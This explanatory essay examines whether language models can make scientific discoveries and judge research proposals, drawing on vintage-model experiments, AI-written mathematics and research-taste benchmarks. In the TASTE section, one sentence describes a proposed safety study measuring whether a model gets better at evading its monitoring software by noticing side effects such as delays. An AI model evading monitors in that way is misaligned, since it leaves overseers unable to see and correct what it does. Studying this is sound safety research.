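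The network turns numbers into angles. On a clock with p hours, it in effect gives each possible answer c to the sum a + b the score

Σₖ cos(2πk(a + b − c) / p)

where each k is a circle that turns at a different speed. For 8 + 6 on a 12-hour clock, a circle with k = 1 gives a score of 1 to two o'clock and 0.87 to one o'clock and three o'clock, so the right answer barely stands out. A circle with k = 5 also gives 1 to two o'clock, but gives −0.87 to its neighbours. Adding the two scores gives 2 for the right answer and 0 for the neighbours.

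A 2026 study found related machinery in Llama-3.1-8B, a 2024 language model with 8 billion weights that was trained on general text. The researchers asked questions such as "What month is eight months after June?" The model converted June to 6, added 8 to get 14, and converted 14 to February, rather than using a circle with 12 positions, which the researchers had expected. The same 28 units in one layer handled ordinary sums, months, weekdays and hours. This overlap would be unexpected if the model had memorised each kind of answer separately.

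Another study of a Llama-3 model describes how the model does arithmetic as a collection of rules that each apply to a limited range of numbers. The two descriptions may describe the same mechanism at different levels of detail, or the general procedure may cover only part of what the model does. Either way, finding a general procedure does not imply that the model always uses it.

### One stored fact or many separate rules?

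In these experiments, some networks trained only to predict sequences built internal states that mirror a board, a map or the rules of addition, and used them to produce answers. Others with excellent scores relied largely on regularities in their training examples, and a model that has the right structure may still fail to use it. The taxi and Othello results suggest that the outcome depends a lot on how varied the training examples are. Training on examples from experts, which contain few mistakes and few odd situations, can work less well than training on random ones.

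It is uncertain how far this carries over to the largest current models, because nobody can trace most of what they do. Queloz and Beckmann treat the small networks as proof of what this type of system can learn. They also cite research suggesting that larger networks generalise better, partly because larger networks have room for procedures that are rarely needed. That research is a reason to expect more structure in a model such as GPT-6 Astra, but it doesn't show that the structure is there.

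A model may have one representation of a fact that many answers depend on, or a separate rule for each kind of answer. Researchers could test this by changing a single connection in the model's internal states, for example so that Dallas belongs to Ohio, and then asking for the capital of the state containing Dallas, its governor, its time zone and the states next to it. If the answers depend on one stored fact, they should all change together, and the capital should become Columbus. If the model relies on separate associations, it might give Ohio's governor and still name Austin as the capital.

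Researchers could compare these results with questions about an invented town that the prompt places in Texas. Pretraining could not have created a direct link from the town's name to Austin, so the model would have to use the state to answer correctly. A model that answers equally well about both places, but keeps saying "Austin" after the change to Dallas, would have both the structure and the shortcut. The shortcut would have determined the answers that failed to change.

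## Can models reach what their training data did not contain?

A model with an accurate map of Manhattan has still learned only streets that people had already built. Critics who call AI backward-looking doubt that it could find anything people don't already know. A new finding can be an answer, a method or a concept. A new answer settles a question people already know how to ask, such as whether a conjecture is true. A new method, such as calculus in the seventeenth century, gives people a way of finding answers that they can reuse on other problems. A new concept changes which questions people can ask. Before Einstein, for example, nobody could have asked how strongly the sun curves space-time.

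### The Einstein test

In February 2026, Demis Hassabis, head of the AI company Google DeepMind, proposed a test of whether AI can come up with new concepts. According to the transcript in IISc's *Fireside Chat* (2026), he would train an AI system on knowledge up to 1911 and see whether it could come up with general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. He said today's systems clearly couldn't do this, but he expected it to become possible eventually.

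In a more detailed version of the Einstein test, a committee of experts chooses the discovery so that developers cannot prepare for it. The system receives only what people knew before the discovery, and the testers tell it which problems puzzled scientists at the time. It can also request experiments, and a team supplies the data for any that were feasible in that period. The system passes if its theory is formally equivalent to the historical one or goes beyond it.

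The testers could easily reveal too much. Someone who knows general relativity will be tempted to mention the drift in Mercury's orbit and the fact that all bodies fall at the same rate, and to leave out the many other puzzles of 1911 that led nowhere. The cutoff date also matters. Einstein first wrote in 1907 that gravity and acceleration are locally equivalent, and returned to the idea in a 1911 paper. Zahavy considers this the leap that models cannot make, but a system trained on everything up to 1911 could have read about it, and its main task would be to find the right mathematics. A cutoff of 1906 would test whether a system could make the leap itself.

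A system that passed without leaks or hints would refute the claim that a model trained on old text can only rearrange old ideas, though Searle could still deny that the system understood gravity. A failure would be much less informative, because thousands of physicists had the same knowledge in 1911 and hardly any of them were looking for such a theory. A small model might also fail just because it cannot do the mathematics.

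### Models trained only on old text

*Time Machine Experiments* (2026) warns that telling a current model to pretend that it is 1911 does not reliably remove its later knowledge. Researchers therefore train "vintage models" from scratch on old text. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes one with 13 billion weights, trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, patents and scientific journals.

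To find out how well talkie anticipates the future, they gave it nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events and measured its surprise in bits per byte:

bits per byte = L / (n ln 2)

Here L is the total penalty for the description, calculated from the model's probabilities as in training, and n is the description's length in bytes, about one per character in English. Dividing by ln 2 converts the penalty into bits, and each extra bit halves the probability. Suppose two descriptions are 100 characters long and score 1.1 and 1.3. Their total penalties are 110 and 130 bits, so the model gives the second a probability 2²⁰ (about a million) times lower.

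Talkie's surprise rose for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) found a similar rise with TypewriterLM, a model of 7.24 billion weights trained on English text from 1700 to 1913. A modern model's surprise at the same events stayed roughly flat. These results confirm that the cutoffs mostly kept later text out of the training data.

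Surprise is a poor measure of foresight, however, because a model can give a description a low probability just because of its wording. In *Wieszcz-XIX*, Kocur (2026) trained small models on Polish text up to 1918. The largest model's loss was about 3.1 bits per byte higher on later vocabulary than on vocabulary of the period, while modern Polish models showed no such gap. A vintage model that predicted space travel would still give the name "Sputnik" a low probability. Researchers could avoid this problem by comparing outcomes that people of the time could have described equally well, such as Britain and Germany being at war or at peace in 1940.

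Levine and colleagues also tested whether talkie could learn to program, since digital computers did not exist in 1930. They showed it a few example functions in Python and gave it 100 attempts at each new problem. All its correct programs were either one simple line or a slight change to one of the examples. In one case, it received a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places forward in the alphabet, and it wrote the decoding function by changing a plus sign to a minus sign.

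Levine and colleagues think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions. But with 100 attempts, talkie could easily have succeeded by luck. If it made this change in only 3% of its attempts, it would have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. How often it made the change and whether it preferred the correct version to other small edits would be better evidence. Models of the same design trained on the modern web, which includes a lot of code, did far better. The vintage models improved with size, but slowly.

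Michael Hla's project *Machina Mirabilis* came closest to the Einstein test. Hla trained GPT-1900, a model with 3.29 billion weights, on text from before 1900 and gave it experimental findings that later led to modern physics. The model produced fragments of quantum ideas, such as the suggestion that light consists of definite amounts of energy, but not a theory. Part of this suggestion was already in books from before 1900, since Newton had described light as a stream of particles. Readers who know the later physics can also spot a promising sentence that nobody in 1900 would have picked out. Luo and colleagues point out that GPT-1900 learned to follow instructions from answers written by modern language models, which may have brought in some later physics.

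### Why the vintage results are inconclusive

Vintage models are still weak, even on subjects that their training text covers. Luo and colleagues asked several of them about events before their cutoffs and counted an answer as correct if it gave the year and some accurate further information:

| Model, after instruction training | Cutoff | Weights | Earlier events recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 34.5% |
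| TypewriterLM, better version | 1913 | 7.24 billion | 6.2% |
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.29 billion | 5.6% |

One reason is that Talkie was trained on 260 billion tokens, about a fiftieth of the training text of a leading model in early 2024. Another is the quality of the text, which software has to read from scans of old pages. Levine and colleagues found that with the same amount of computing, a model trained on text from conventional scanning software achieved only 30% of the performance of one trained on human transcriptions. Simple cleaning raised this to about 70%. Newer software reads scans more accurately but sometimes inserts modern facts. Kocur found that 45% of sampled passages were too damaged to correct by hand, and that the year 1289 had become 1989 in the scanned text of a Polish encyclopaedia.

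Modern tests also put vintage models at a disadvantage. Luo and colleagues took a multiple-choice test of common sense, kept the questions on timeless subjects such as cooking and fishing, and rewrote many of them in the style of the 1800s. TypewriterLM's score rose from 36% to 40%, while the score of GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model, fell from 48% to 41%.

Later knowledge leaks into the training data despite careful filtering. When asked who was president in 1936, talkie names Franklin Roosevelt and lists New Deal laws. It also has information about the United Nations and the division of Germany. TypewriterLM had information about the Civil Rights Act of 1964 because library catalogues may date a journal by its first issue, which let much later volumes through the filter. Such leaks were rare in Luo and colleagues' test, where no model recalled more than 0.9% of later events, even by a looser standard.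 But a single later physics textbook in the training data could invalidate the Einstein test.

Both talkie and TypewriterLM were also trained almost entirely on English text. Einstein published in German, and an important account of the mathematics he needed had appeared in French. A model trained only on English would lack much of the material he had.

A larger model could overcome some of these limits. Levine and colleagues planned to release one comparable to GPT-3 in the summer of 2026, and estimated that they could collect more than a trillion tokens of old text. In September, *Time Machine Experiments* still listed talkie among the largest vintage models, and Kocur's more recent ones have at most 349 million weights. Felin and Holweg's imaginary model of 1633 would have far less text to train on than any of these models. So the experiments do not yet show whether a model as capable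 as GPT-6 Astra, but with no knowledge of relativity, could discover it.

### Predicting results before they appear

Researchers can also test current models on events after their training ended. In a 2024 study by Xiaoliang Luo, Bradley Love and colleagues, language models and neuroscientists had to choose between two versions of the summary of a recent experiment, one with the real result and one with a plausible altered result. The researchers counted the version whose text a model predicted better as its choice. The models were right about 81% of the time, and the neuroscientists about 63%.

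In 2025, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues ran a similar test for AI research, presenting pairs of ideas for improving AI systems and asking which would score better in experiments. On ideas about language technology, a model they had trained for the task was right 64% of the time, while experts were right 49% of the time, no better than guessing. The model did about as well on unpublished ideas, so memory of the papers can't explain its accuracy.

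These answers are new in that the results were not in the training data, but a forecaster can be right without having a new idea. Many experiments resemble earlier ones, and someone who has read thousands of papers will know which kinds of result are common. Felin and Holweg would not be surprised, since they accept that AI can be good at predicting from past data. They doubt that it can predict results that past data make improbable. Researchers could address this doubt by reporting separately how the models did when most experts had been wrong.

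An AI system also won one of the seasonal Metaculus Cups in 2026. In these tournaments, people and programs give probabilities for events over the following months. The win is evidence that AI can compete with good human forecasters, although luck could have affected the result of a single tournament. Forecasting systems usually read the latest news, so their success provides little evidence about how far a model can get on its training data alone.

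### Can mathematics set a limit in advance?

Two preprints of November 2026 try to derive what models can discover from the data they learned from. *The Novelty Horizon H_N* (2026) argues that a model's knowledge is strictly confined within its training data. It defines the territory that the data cover as

Ω = {(x, y) : P(x, y) > 0}

where P(x, y) is how often input x occurs with output y in the training data. The definition also depends on a rule for which points are close enough to count. With a strict rule, Ω excludes every sentence that nobody has written before, and models write such sentences all the time. With a generous rule, Ω may include undiscovered theorems whose proofs consist of familiar steps. The argument therefore cannot set a limit until somebody justifies a particular rule. The distinction between interpolation and extrapolation has the same difficulty.

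*Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) takes a more promising approach. It uses a statistical estimate, named after I. J. Good and Alan Turing, of how much a sample has missed:

chance that the next item is new ≈ N₁ / N

Here N is the number of items in the sample and N₁ is the number that occur only once. If a body of text contains 10,000 statements of fact and 1,500 of them appear only once, the chance that the next statement from the same source will be new is about 15%. Discoveries must come from the statements missing from the text, but so do a model's inventions, such as a false date of birth for a real person. According to the preprint, the missing statements include a small frontier of plausible conjectures and far more falsehoods beyond it, and even the frontier does not fully separate discoveries from errors.

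The estimate is less useful for major discoveries, because it assumes that the next statement comes from the same source as the others. Researchers can use it to estimate how many people's birthdays are missing from a text, but they could not have sampled the theory of general relativity from anybody's writing in 1911, because nobody had written it down yet.

### New answers to open problems

In mathematics, a checker can separate discoveries from errors. Mathematicians also keep lists of questions that many people have tried to answer, which helps because a new answer to a question nobody has asked may be worthless. But it can be hard to establish that an answer is new. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* recounts how, in October 2025, an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten Erdős problems that had been open for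 decades. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems, explained that "open" on his site meant only that he did not know of a solution. GPT-5 had found existing papers that he had missed.

Bloom later helped to select the 68 Erdős problems in Epoch AI's test. GPT-6 Astra solved two of them on a fixed budget. The total across all reported attempts, including those outside the budget, is five, or about 7%. New answers to serious questions are therefore possible but still far from routine.

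On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts, mostly produced by a model it has not released, and grouped them into 372 families of related results. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant. If each family answers one problem, OpenAI published answers to about one problem in eleven. This is not a success rate, because OpenAI may have left out correct but minor results. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, wants the company to publish the failures too.

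Within a day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*. OpenAI also revised fourteen others. A company representative said OpenAI had published about half the results without full verification. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported in late November that about 42% of the main results had a proof in Lean. Sutherland expects most of the manuscripts to be correct or repairable, but some to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

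A proof in Lean guarantees only that the conclusion follows from the assumptions as they are written in its formal language. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* explains that mathematicians still have to examine those assumptions and judge whether the result is significant. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at thirty manuscripts in his field. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that he found seven relevant and that only one had been formally checked in Lean.

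It is also unclear who chose the problems. Some were famous, so the model did not think of those. But several mathematicians told Scientific American that other questions were so specific, or so contrary to what experts believed, that they doubted anyone at OpenAI had come up with them, and suggested that the model had. OpenAI did not reply to the magazine on this point and has not published the prompts. If the mathematicians are right, the manuscripts contain some evidence about how well a model chooses questions, but nobody outside the company can tell which ones the model chose.

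It is also not always clear where a model's ideas came from. In September, OpenAI had announced a solution to a case of the Navier–Stokes problem, which is whether the equations for fluid motion always have well-behaved solutions. According to Mint, the model took about 88 hours to find the solution, and formalising and checking it took another 17. Alpöge and another mathematician, Tristan Buckmaster, had been working on the same problem. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) reports that they accused OpenAI of accessing their data and using their ideas, which OpenAI denies. Checking a proof can establish that it is correct, but not whether the model found its main idea independently.

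Despite these doubts, the claim that models produce new mathematical knowledge only by luck is no longer tenable. Even without the unchecked manuscripts, the checked ones, the Erdős solutions and Alpöge's proof are together much harder to attribute to luck than a single proof would be. This evidence does not show that models can produce such results without help in choosing the problem, and it comes from a field in which a computer can discard the models' mistakes.

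### From an answer to a method

Mathematicians often value a proof more for its method than for its conclusion. One of OpenAI's manuscripts claims that the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros govern the distribution of the primes, has no zeros with a real part above 7/8. In Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*, the mathematician Alex Kontorovich says that a person who proved this would instantly win a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. The Riemann Hypothesis implies this too, because it puts all the relevant zeros at a real part of exactly 1/2. Alpöge's proof of the hypothesis in November therefore settled the manuscript's claim, whether or not the manuscript's own argument is correct, so any remaining value in that argument lies in its method.

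Until someone understands an argument well enough to explain it and apply it elsewhere, it gives mathematicians only an answer. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of OpenAI's texts "AI slop". The mathematician Melissa Lee writes in Information Age that a senior colleague tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it unintelligible. The fault may lie in the writing rather than the mathematics. Hector Pasten, a mathematician in Chile, found that the manuscripts he looked at were better at citing other people's work.

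A counterexample from July 2026 has already got further. The Jacobian conjecture concerns maps built from polynomials, such as

(x, y) → (x + y², y)

Another polynomial map, (x, y) → (x − y², y), undoes this one. Mathematicians use a map's derivatives to compute a quantity called its Jacobian determinant, which is 1 everywhere in this example. The conjecture was that whenever the determinant is a nonzero constant, some polynomial map undoes the original. Refuting it requires a map that has such a determinant but sends two different points to the same place, because nothing can then recover both points. A computer can check such a map quickly.

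Anthropic's model Fable found a counterexample. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (Shalyt, Regev and colleagues, 2026) reports that its construction was hard to understand at first, but that people then worked out how it works geometrically and generalised it. A later paper describes an infinite family of such maps. The model's answer led to a method, and people did much of the work of extracting it.

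Shalyt and colleagues also cite an OpenAI model that disproved a conjecture by Erdős about how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The model combined techniques from two areas of mathematics. This is stronger evidence that a model can find a method itself, even though both techniques were already known.

### Is AI moving away from new theories?

Hassabis has said that solving a conjecture is not enough. According to heise online's *Google DeepMind CEO*, he thinks AI will only bring about the breakthroughs he hopes for when it can propose groundbreaking conjectures. Shalyt and colleagues make a related complaint about physics. They sort discoveries into three rough classes:

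| Discovery | Human examples | AI examples |
|---|---|---|
| A new solution or capability | Transistors | Predicting weather and the shapes of proteins |
| A new equation or law | Kepler's laws | A formula for the concentration of dark matter |
| A new principle or mathematical framework | Calculus, field theory | None |

Shalyt and colleagues argue that AI is going through the history of physics backwards. Ancient astronomers predicted eclipses from repeating patterns, Kepler found equations, and Newton found principles from which the equations followed. Early AI programs such as BACON searched data for explicit equations. The most prominent recent systems, such as AlphaFold for proteins and GraphCast for weather, predict extremely well but give no equations that a person could read. Shalyt and colleagues warn that if this continues, AI may become superb at prediction without ever proposing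 a serious theory of quantum gravity.

They present this as an apparent trend, not a law, and attribute it to what people choose to build. The evidence is thin even for a trend, because they chose prominent examples instead of counting discoveries, and some of those examples point the other way. In early 2026, physicists used language models to find explicit formulas for the probabilities of certain particle collisions, and these formulas belong in the second class. AlphaFold's lack of equations may also have more to do with proteins than with AI, since Shalyt and colleagues allow that some subjects may have no simple theory to find.

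The empty place in the table is more telling, but new frameworks are rare. Suppose that all the world's physicists together produce one every ten years. If AI systems had been just as productive for the past two years, the expected number would be 0.2, and the chance of seeing none would be

e^(−0.2) ≈ 82%

So the absence of a new framework so far is weak evidence that AI cannot produce one.

Shalyt and colleagues make a better argument, based on how physicists found such theories. They doubt that current systems work as Einstein did, from principles to a theory and only then to observations. A large enough search will turn up plenty of new ideas, so they do not think the obstacle is a lack of creativity. It is harder to estimate which idea will be worth the effort, and then to pursue it for years while the rest of the field disagrees. Training that rewards answers people find plausible may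 even discourage this.

The argument describes what developers have trained systems to do so far, and particle physicists are already planning other uses. *Blueprint for an AI-Enabled Particle Theory Community* (2026) describes two ways to develop theories, building them from principles and inferring them from large datasets, and predicts that AI will help with both. Shalyt and colleagues describe a program that starts with the physics we observe at low energies and searches for deeper theories that would produce it. The program searches among known kinds of fields and symmetries, so it could find a new theory without needing a new concept.

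In mathematics, Shalyt and colleagues mention a framework that belongs in the third class. It unifies many separate formulas for constants such as π, and the 2024 paper they cite for it calls the discovery "algorithm-assisted". They don't credit an AI system with the framework, but the example suggests that a new concept could emerge gradually from a machine's answers and people's efforts to explain them, which would make it difficult to say who had the idea.

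Shalyt and colleagues suggest testing whether AI systems can form new concepts by placing them in artificial worlds with hidden laws. A programmer could, for example, simulate a universe in which the force between two bodies depends on a property with no counterpart in our physics. A system could then run experiments there and propose a theory, for which it would have to invent the missing property. The programmer could check whether the theory predicts the results of new experiments. The system could not have learned the answer from an old book, and researchers could repeat the test with thousands of different worlds, whereas a test set in 1911 can use only one.

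## Can models judge which research proposals matter?

A funder choosing between two research proposals cannot check which will turn out better, because nobody has done the research yet. In a simulated world, a programmer can check whether a system's theory predicts the result of the next experiment, but tests of a model's research taste, its ability to judge which untested ideas deserve pursuit, must use a proxy for the right answer. Researchers have used an expert's preference, the journal that published the work, the citations it received and reviewers' opinions of its methods. Models do well on some of these tests and badly on others.

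### Agreeing with AI safety researchers

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could predict which of two research proposals an experienced researcher preferred. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, which were about preventing harm from AI systems. One proposal was to measure whether a model gets better at evading the software that monitors it if it can notice side effects such as delays.

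Ten researchers scored the proposals from 1, for a typical idea from a language model, to 5, for one worthy of an experienced full-time researcher. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Before the discussions, two researchers preferred the same proposal in a pair only 53% of the time, barely more often than chance. Baig and colleagues therefore kept only pairs that a researcher had scored at least two points apart and felt strongly confident about after discussion. They also limited how often each proposal could appear, which left 92 pairs. They estimate that other researchers would agree with the chosen answers for these unusually clear cases 77% of the time.

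The nineteen models they tested scored between about 41% and 60%, and Anthropic's Fable 5 did best. With 92 pairs, the standard error of a 60% score is

√(0.6 × 0.4 / 92) ≈ 0.051

This gives a 95% interval of roughly 50% to 70%. The human estimate, based on 85 pairs, has a similar margin of about nine points. The 17-point gap is about two and a half times its standard error, so it is probably real. But many pairs share a proposal, so the true uncertainty is larger than these formulas give.

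Fable 5 covered a little over a third of the distance from guessing to the human level:

(60 − 50) / (77 − 50) ≈ 37%

Given the interval for its score, the true share could be anything from zero to about three quarters. Luck could explain the whole result, because if nineteen models all guessed independently, we should expect the luckiest to score about 60%. There is some evidence against this. Fable 5 improved from 48% to 60% when it reasoned for longer, and from 46% to 58% when it had to score one proposal at a time. But both comparisons use the same 92 pairs.

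Part of the models' difficulty came from the format. In 18 pairs, both proposals answered the same question, and models judged how well they answered it despite instructions not to. Baig and colleagues report that the models' accuracy on these pairs rose by 17 points when the question was left out. On the other 74 pairs, Fable 5 scored 69%.

The labels also have weaknesses. One researcher's preference decided each pair, and two people supplied 65 of the 92 answers. A reader of the version of *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong calculated that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and objected that this was too little for a considered opinion. The reader made the same complaint about the models, which wrote little and could not search the web. The results therefore compare people's quick judgements with those of models, and they predate GPT-6 Astra.

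### Guessing where a paper was published

Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, used journals' decisions instead. They reduced each recent management article to a short pitch giving its research question and theoretical framing, without the results or the journal's name. A model had to classify the pitch as coming from an exceptional, strong, fair or limited journal. Each tier had 30 pitches, so guessing would score 25%.

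Eleven leading models averaged 31.1%, and the best scored 38.8%. Forty-eight journal editors and editorial board members also did poorly, averaging 36.2% individually. Their majority vote was right on 41.6% of the 89 pitches where it did not tie. Gong and colleagues then trained four models further on 4,479 other pitches, each labelled with its journal's tier, and these models scored between 55.0% and 59.2%.

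The untrained models may have been able to tell good pitches from bad ones better than their low scores suggest. Suppose a model rates limited pitches as fair, fair ones as strong, and both strong and exceptional ones as exceptional. It keeps nearly all of the correct order but scores 25%, the same as guessing. Something like this happened in the test, where six of the eleven models never used the lowest tier and Claude Opus 4.6 put 87% of the pitches in a single tier.

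When Gong and colleagues showed models two pitches and asked which was better, models without the extra training did much better than in the four-tier test. GPT-5.2 chose the pitch from the higher tier 78.7% of the time, and GPT-4.1 76.0%. After training on journal tiers, GPT-4.1 reached 84.3%. So the training somewhat improved the models' ability to rank pitches, but much of the gap in the four-tier test came from learning where the boundaries between tiers lie in this field. The editors may also have had trouble with these boundaries, since they agreed moderately on the order of the pitches but hardly at all on the exact tiers. They did not take the paired test, so we don't know whether they would have beaten the models without the extra training.

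It is also unclear what the trained models learned to recognise. When Gong and colleagues shortened the pitches to brief statements of the idea, GPT-4.1's score fell only from 55.0% to 49.2%, but the smaller GPT-4.1-nano's fell from 57.5% to 33.3%. The smaller model had apparently relied on the wording or framing of the full pitches. In seven other social sciences, the best trained model's score ranged from 55.0% in public administration to 85.5% in psychology. Gong and colleagues suggest that publishing practices may be more standardised in some fields, but they have not measured this.

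### Predicting citations

Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, define a paper's potential impact as the number of citations it can be expected to collect over all future years:

I(p) = Σₜ E[cₜ(p)]

Here cₜ(p) is the number of new citations that paper p receives in year t, and E is the expected value. Future citations aren't known yet, so the researchers used the citations papers had received so far. They assembled 720,341 pairs of papers from the same field and period in which one paper had significantly more citations. They then trained models with reinforcement learning to pick the more cited paper from the titles and abstracts.

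Each model judged every test pair twice, with the papers in opposite orders, and got credit only if it was right both times. A model that guessed independently each time would score 25%, and one that always chose the first paper would score zero. The best trained judge, with 30 billion weights, improved from 69.7% to 82.7%. GPT-5.4 scored 81.6% without this training, so a strong general model could already predict what gets cited nearly as well. Training helped small models more, but part of the gain came from making their answers consistent when the order changed. One with 1.5 billion weights went from 5.3% to 61.9%, and its initial score was so far below 25% that it must usually have been choosing by position.

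The judge also scored 83.1% on papers from 2025, after its training data ended. It still outperformed the original model on pairs of papers linked to the same researcher or on very similar topics, so it is unlikely to have learned only to recognise famous authors or popular subjects. Tong and colleagues did not test people on the same pairs, so there is no human score for comparison.

*TastyBench*, a small project from 2025, used citations as well but found that models were bad at predicting them. Its material was 38 papers from early 2024 on improving language models' reasoning with reinforcement learning. The correct order was the order of their citation velocity, the slope b in

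citations(t) = a + bt

fitted to each paper's first 15 months. Models read a paragraph about each paper's approach and chose between papers two at a time, and the choices produced a ranking. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 were about equally ineffective, even when the prompt told them that citation velocity was all that mattered. Gemini did better with the papers' full introductions and methods, where its ranking had a correlation of 0.525 with the correct one. But those sections often discuss the results, so this was no longer a test of judging an untested idea.

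These findings are compatible with those of Tong and colleagues, who chose pairs with a clear difference. The 38 papers here were all on one narrow topic and had at least 20 citations, which makes them harder to rank. The sample is also small. With 38 papers, 95% of random rankings would have a correlation between about −0.32 and 0.32, so the test could easily miss a modest ability.

### Rejecting unsound plans

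A funder also needs to know whether a proposed experiment could answer its question. For *SoundnessBench*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) selected papers submitted to ICLR, a major machine-learning conference, that had received clearly high or clearly low soundness ratings from reviewers. They reconstructed 1,099 proposals from these papers, leaving out the results, and asked twelve models to classify each one as high or low in soundness.

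| Instructions to the models | Weak proposals approved | Sound proposals approved | Average accuracy on the two kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 74.0% | 91.8% | 58.9% |
| Reject unless clearly strong | 19.9% | 36.2% | 58.2% |

The last column averages the share of weak proposals rejected and the share of sound ones approved. Guessing would give 50%. The strict instructions made the models much harsher but, on average, no better at telling the two kinds apart. Claude Opus 4.6 improved from 63% to 69% on this measure, while GPT-5.4 fell from 70% to 50% because it rejected every proposal.

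The reviewers had seen the complete papers, so their ratings may reflect results that the models did not have. To check this, Ho and colleagues asked twelve machine-learning researchers to judge 327 of the proposals without the results. Under the standard instructions, the models still approved 64.8% of the proposals that these researchers judged weak. The models could detect some flaws, though. When Ho and colleagues inserted experiments that plainly did not fit the hypothesis into 100 good proposals, GPT-5.4's approval rate dropped from 77% to 1%, but it had trouble with subtler flaws.

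This test measures soundness, which is different from importance. A carefully controlled study of whether coins land heads more often on Tuesdays would be sound but unimportant. Still, if a model used to judge importance approves three quarters of the weak proposals, it will often recommend proposals with promising questions and experiments that cannot answer them.

### Why the scores differ

| Test | Answer treated as correct | Guessing | People | Models without special training | Models trained on such labels |
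|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baig and colleagues | One researcher's confident preference | 50% | 77% | 41–60% | Not tested |
| Gong and colleagues, four tiers | Tier of the journal | 25% | 36% individually, 42% by majority | 31% on average | 55–59% |
| Gong and colleagues, pairs | Higher-tier journal | 50% | Not tested | 74–79% | 84% |
| Tong and colleagues | More citations | 25% | Not tested | 69–82% for strong models | 83% for the best |
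| *TastyBench* | Order of citation velocity | Correlation of 0 | Not tested | Poor | Not tested |
| Ho and colleagues | Reviewers' soundness ratings | 50% | Not tested | 59% on average | Not tested |

Some labels are easier to predict because they combine many people's opinions. If each researcher in a field has a 60% chance of preferring the better of two ideas, a majority of 101 researchers judging independently will prefer it about 98% of the time. A paper's citations add up the choices of many researchers, whereas in *TASTE* a single researcher decided the label for each pair. In transcripts of the researchers' discussions, 21% of the disagreements arose because they weighed or combined importance, novelty and feasibility differently, and a model can't determine from two proposals whose weights to use.

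Training matters most when the label depends on a local convention, such as which journals count as exceptional. Pretraining gives a model a good idea of what researchers admire, but little practice in sorting pitches into four tiers. Baig and colleagues tried putting examples of the researchers' preferences in the prompt, which helped only some models. Models often used the examples to look for techniques that particular researchers liked, which would help little with a different group.

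The tests also differ in how much their ideas vary. The proposals in *TASTE* came from one model, after several rounds of selection, and 86% of the researchers' ratings were 3 or lower. The published papers that Tong and colleagues used varied more, and some had already failed to attract much interest. Together, the tests suggest that current models can often predict which of two clearly different ideas a field will receive better. They are much less reliable at choosing among similar proposals, which is what a funder with many good applications has to do.

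### Importance or popularity?

Tong and colleagues defend their use of citations by appealing to the philosopher David Hume, who argued in *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757) that taste is more than private preference because the joint verdict of qualified judges can provide a standard. They also cite Immanuel Kant's idea of taste as a shared sense that takes account of how others might judge. On this view, the researchers who build on a paper are its judges, and they give their verdict by citing it.

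But Hume wanted his judges to have practice, to compare many works and to free themselves from prejudice, and a citation count cannot guarantee any of this. Researchers may cite a paper because it contains a convenient dataset, because a famous laboratory wrote it or because they think it is wrong. Hume also gave great weight to lasting admiration, such as that for Homer, who was admired in Athens and Rome and still admired in Paris and London two thousand years later. A count taken after 15 months cannot show whether researchers' interest will last. Hume's argument gives more support to labels that experts assign decades later.

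Gong and colleagues also criticise citations as a measure, because they accumulate slowly and depend partly on the journal's prestige and the authors' connections. They prefer journal acceptance because editors decide before any citations exist. They argue that individual reviewers are unreliable but that their errors largely cancel out over thousands of decisions. This reasoning, like that about the 101 judges, works only if the errors are independent. If most reviewers distrust an unfamiliar method, adding more reviewers will make the field's verdict more consistent without making it more accurate. Gong and colleagues acknowledge evidence that peer review favours incremental over novel work, and accept that models trained on its decisions may inherit this bias.

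The citation judge's ability to generalise could support either side. Tong and colleagues found that the judge also predicted which of two papers had received better scores from reviewers, with 88.5% accuracy, and which had attracted more attention online, with 86.3%. It may have learned to recognise quality, which all three measures partly reflect, or it may have learned what appeals to people in the field, which would also produce citations, good reviews and online attention. *The Scientific Research Taste Benchmark (SciTaste-Bench)* (2026) combines seven components into an index, with the same weights in every subject from physics to finance, but averaging cannot remove a preference for fashionable work if all the components share it.

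Messenger RNA research shows how much harm this preference can do. In the 1990s, the biochemist Katalin Karikó repeatedly failed to win grants for her work on it, and her university demoted her. The work later contributed to vaccines against Covid-19 and won her a share of a Nobel Prize. A model trained on those grant panels' decisions would have learned to reject proposals like hers, and a test that used the same decisions as labels would have scored these rejections as good judgement.

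Defenders of the models can reply that people made those decisions. Panel members had learned what good research looks like from the same journals and successful applications that a model would learn from. If learning from past approval makes someone unable to judge importance, then most human experts can't judge it either.

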